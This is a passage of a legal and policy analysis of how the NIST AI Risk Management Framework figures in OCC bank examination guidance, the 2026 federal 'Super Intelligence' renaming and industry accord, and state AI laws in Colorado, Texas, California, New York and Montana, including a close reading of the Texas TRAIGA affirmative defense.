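| Intended user | Financial institutions | Bank examiners |
| Structure | NIST's four functions, with 230 control objectives | Purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance |
| How it scales | By the institution's stage of AI adoption | By the consequences of failure or misuse |
| Stated basis | The AI RMF | The bank's existing risk management and OCC guidance |

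The OCC's framework is mainly for generative AI and AI agents. If a bank lets an agent issue refunds, an examiner could ask what the agent may do, what happens if it pays the wrong person, who can stop it, how refunds continue if the agent fails, and what evidence shows that the controls work. A bank that had worked through the FS AI RMF should be able to answer most of these questions, but it might need to reorganize its evidence.

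In the OCC's view, an agent's power to act can matter more than how advanced it is, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. OMB's M-25-21, by contrast, does not cover systems whose behaviour comes only from rules written by people.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI and can include it in their existing credit, compliance and operational risk work. The AI RMF is compatible with this, since NIST lets organizations set their own risk tolerance, but a bank that built a standalone AI RMF programme would be doing more than the OCC asks. The OCC's framework consists largely of illustrative considerations rather than rules, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. Banks may still give more weight to examiners'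 questions than to the Treasury's 230 objectives, because examiners can follow up on their questions.

### Super Intelligence and the White House Accord

The OCC writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it once wrote "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers all the technology that agencies previously called AI, including simple systems, and does not mean that a system is smarter than people.

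The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). An internal State Department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but preserved legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Anyone checking whether an agency uses the AI RMF now has to search under both terms. Companies that sell to agencies may also need to note in their mappings that the two terms mean the same thing.

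On the same day, the White House announced an accord signed by six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies agreed to dates for their commitments in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

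| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public its plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

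None of these five commitments refers to the AI RMF. An auditor could use the framework as a checklist for a company's governance, but it doesn't define how safe a frontier model must be to pass, so the company and its auditor would still have to agree on that. Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee the auditor's independence, and the same is true of the attestations companies already buy. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

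## What state laws offer or ask of those who follow the framework

Some states have given the AI RMF more legal weight than federal agencies have. A 2024 Colorado law made it a benchmark for companies' risk programmes and part of a legal defense, but the state repealed the law before it took effect. Texas law now provides a defense that names the Generative AI Profile, but law firms describe that defense in ways that don't match the statute.

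### The original Colorado AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race or disability. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision that significantly affected someone's access to jobs, loans, housing, health care or certain other services.

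Most deployers also needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. A deployer therefore did not have to meet all 72 of the AI RMF's subcategories. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions.

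The affirmative defense was more demanding. A company sued by the attorney general had to prove both of these things:

1. It discovered and cured the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
2. It otherwise complied with the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or with a framework the attorney general had designated.

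So following a framework was not enough for the defense; a company also had to cure the violation. Either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the benchmark for a risk programme, but the defense joined them with "and", so a company relying on them needed both. A company with only an AI RMF mapping would have had to argue that the AI RMF also counted as "another" framework, which is a strained reading.

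An employer whose internal review found that its résumé screener marked down older applicants would have met one of the defense's two requirements by fixing the screener. It would also have had to show that it complied with a framework that has no threshold for compliance, so the attorney general could have disputed almost any such claim. The defense applied only to the attorney general's suits under the Act, so an applicant could still have sued under existing discrimination law.

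The Act separately created a rebuttable presumption that companies had used reasonable care if they met their duties under the Act and the attorney general's rules. For most deployers, those duties included the risk programme, so following the AI RMF could have indirectly helped them qualify for the presumption.

### How Colorado dropped the framework

The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. After businesses complained that it was too complex, lawmakers moved the date to 30 June, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The AI developer xAI then challenged the law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement on 27 April 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that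 summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. The new law does not mention NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, and it neither requires a risk programme nor provides an affirmative defense. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that it also drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments.

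The new law mainly governs what companies tell people. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or other important services. Developers must give deployers information such as a system's known limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain its role. People can then ask to correct their data and have a human reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

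A company that built an AI RMF programme for the original Act can reuse some of that work, such as its records of limitations and its training for reviewers, but it gets no legal credit for the programme. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, whether or not the company follows any framework. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that chance.

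Colorado's new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Reading the Texas defense

TRAIGA, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating against a protected class. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The law does not require companies to have a risk programme or carry out an impact assessment. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that an earlier Texas bill was closer to Colorado's, with impact assessments and bias testing, but failed after industry opposition.

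Under TRAIGA, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk management framework

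The confusion arises because the last item in the statute puts the condition about the framework before the words "an internal review process", which makes it easy to mistake the condition for the whole defense. Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) describes it that way, saying that companies have a defense if they follow an established standard such as NIST's or if they find problems through their own testing. On that reading, a company with a good enough programme would escape liability even if it never noticed the violation.

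The text better supports the narrower reading, in which the company must also have found the violation through internal review. All four items complete the phrase "discovers a violation of this chapter through". If substantial compliance were enough, the words "an internal review process" would have no purpose, and courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect. The broader reading would also have the strange result of letting a company deliberately build a discriminatory hiring tool and avoid liability because the rest of its risk management was in order.

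Courts must construe TRAIGA broadly to promote its purposes, which include advancing responsible AI development and protecting people from foreseeable risks. Supporters of the broader reading could cite the first purpose, but because of the second, this instruction doesn't settle the question.

Even on the narrower reading, a company that finds a violation through red-team testing can use the defense without following any framework. The AI RMF makes a difference only when the company finds the violation through an internal review that does not count as testing, such as an audit of hiring records.

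Texas also left out Colorado's requirement to cure violations, so a company could in theory find one, do nothing about it and still claim the defense. Read literally, "feedback" from a person who believes a violation has occurred might include the attorney general's notice. A court would probably reject that reading because it would excuse nearly everyone the state accuses.

### What "substantially" and "most recent" mean

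TRAIGA does not define substantial compliance. Many of the actions in the Generative AI Profile won't apply to a given company, so it would make more sense for a court to ask whether the company took the actions relevant to the violation than to count how many it took. A company that completed most of the profile but never checked for bias would have a weak case in a discrimination suit.

The profile is also a poor fit for some systems that TRAIGA covers, such as a model that scores applicants without generating text. The AI RMF itself would suit such a model better and should qualify as "another" recognized framework, as should ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike Colorado, Texas did not require an alternative framework to be as strict as the law itself.

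The July 2024 profile is still the most recent version. If NIST replaces it, a company's mapping could become outdated immediately, because TRAIGA has no grace period. It is also unclear whether "most recent" refers to the date of the violation, the discovery or the lawsuit. The company could argue that the old version was still a recognized framework, or rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead. Either way, a dated mapping that identifies the version used would help. An outside attestation could support a claim of substantial compliance, but it would not show how the company discovered the violation.

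### The presumption of reasonable care

TRAIGA also has a rebuttable presumption that every defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", whether or not the defendant follows the NIST framework. Driscoll writes that companies receive the presumption if they substantially comply with the framework or find violations through internal testing, but the statute has no such condition.

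The presumption of reasonable care may be of little use, though, because TRAIGA's main prohibitions depend on intent and none sets a duty of reasonable care. The wording resembles that of Colorado's original Act and could be left over from the earlier Texas bill.

### What the defense is worth to a Texas company

A manager at a staffing firm in Dallas might tell a language model to reject all applicants over 55. If the attorney general decides that this is intentional discrimination and sends the firm a notice on 1 March, the state cannot sue before 30 April, the 60th day after the notice. The state cannot sue over the violation at all if, before then, the firm cures it, changes its policies as needed and sends a written statement with supporting documents. Both protections apply whether or not the firm uses the AI RMF.

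If the firm does not cure the violation, the penalties are:

| Finding by the court | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| One curable violation | $10,000–$12,000 |
| One uncurable violation | $80,000–$200,000 |
| A violation that continues for 30 days | $60,000–$1.2 million, at $2,000–$40,000 a day |

The firm could delete the manager's instruction in minutes, but it is less clear whether it could cure the rejections it had already sent. TRAIGA does not define "curable" or explain how to count violations. The defense would be most valuable in a case like this, because if a court treated 50 rejected applicants as 50 uncurable violations, the penalty would be between $4 million and $10 million.

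Whether the firm could use it would depend on how the firm learned about the instruction, and possibly on which reading the court adopted:

| How the firm found the violation | Substantially follows a framework? | If internal review is required | If compliance alone is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of hiring records | Yes | Not liable | Not liable |
| Audit of hiring records | No | Liable | Liable |
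| Red-team testing | No | Not liable | Not liable |
| Only from the state's notice | Yes | Probably liable | Not liable |

If the firm has the defense, it owes no penalty under TRAIGA. Rejected applicants could still sue under federal age discrimination law, where the Texas defense would not help.

### Enforcement so far

By early June 2026, Texas had not sued anyone or imposed any penalties under TRAIGA, according to Driscoll, and there is still no known court ruling on the defense. The Texas Attorney General has since begun accepting complaints about AI systems through an online privacy form. After receiving one, the office can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance, limitations and monitoring. A company that had done the Map and Measure work would have most of this information ready.

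The state's biggest recent AI case shows a limit of the defense. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive trade practices laws (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants an injunction to block minors from ChatGPT and require a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). TRAIGA's defense applies only to actions under TRAIGA, so following the framework would not block a deceptive trade practices claim. Driscoll notes that such claims are also easier to prove because the state doesn't have to meet TRAIGA's intent standard.

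Enforcement in Texas may increase in 2027. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for attorney general, and he and the incoming governor have promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The legislature meets that year and could clarify the defense.

### California and other states

California requires some companies to explain how they use standards but does not reward them for using the AI RMF. Under SB 53, a September 2025 law, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The published framework must describe, among other things, how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

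A developer could cite the AI RMF in the framework it publishes under SB 53, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Citing the AI RMF in that framework is therefore riskier than claiming "alignment" with NIST in an ordinary press release, which carries no such penalty under SB 53.

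In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw on the AI RMF when writing guidelines for how the state buys and uses generative AI. The order did not require private companies to adopt the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers the largest frontier developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. California can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules, if that standard is at least as strict. The AI RMF would not qualify, because it has no reporting deadline.

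Montana still uses the approach that Colorado abandoned. Its 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. Insurance regulators are more permissive. Their national association's December 2023 model bulletin, which about half the states have adopted, allows insurers to base their AI programmes on a framework such as AI RMF 1.0.

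### Federal pressure on state laws

An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that mandate bias testing or force companies to alter truthful outputs. Driscoll argues that TRAIGA is less exposed than Colorado's original Act because it prohibits harmful conduct rather than prescribing a process. If he is right, the laws that impose the most requirements on companies that follow the AI RMF are the most vulnerable to federal challenge.

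Congress could have a larger effect than the task force. In May 2026 Duane Morris warned that pending legislation might include a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement. In his signing statement accompanying the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), known as TRAIGA, Governor Greg Abbott said he would direct agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law blocked state AI rules. A moratorium would leave the Texas defense in the law, but companies would have little reason to qualify for it.

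### Should following a framework be a defense?

The best argument for these defenses is that they encourage companies to look for problems. An audit that finds discrimination creates evidence a regulator can use, so a cautious lawyer might advise against one. A defense weakens that reason to avoid audits. It can also give companies a clearer idea of what the state expects, without lawmakers having to write technical rules for every kind of system.

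Under the Texas defense, a company can't know in advance how many of the profile's actions it must take, which version applies or whether it must also discover the violation itself. The AI RMF's flexibility is useful for managing risk, but it makes the framework a poor test of liability because a company can set a lenient target and meet it.

There is also little evidence that following the AI RMF reduces harm. If the framework doesn't prevent many violations, a legal defense based only on following it would mainly shift losses from companies to the people they harmed.

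Colorado's original defense dealt with this problem better because it required the company to find and fix the violation as well as follow a framework. Its weakness was that it required compliance with two long documents, one of which does not define compliance. Texas could improve on both versions by requiring companies to fix the violation and show that they followed only the parts of a framework that bear on it. The Dallas staffing firm would then have to show that it tested for age bias, gave someone the authority to stop the tool and removed the instruction once the audit found it.
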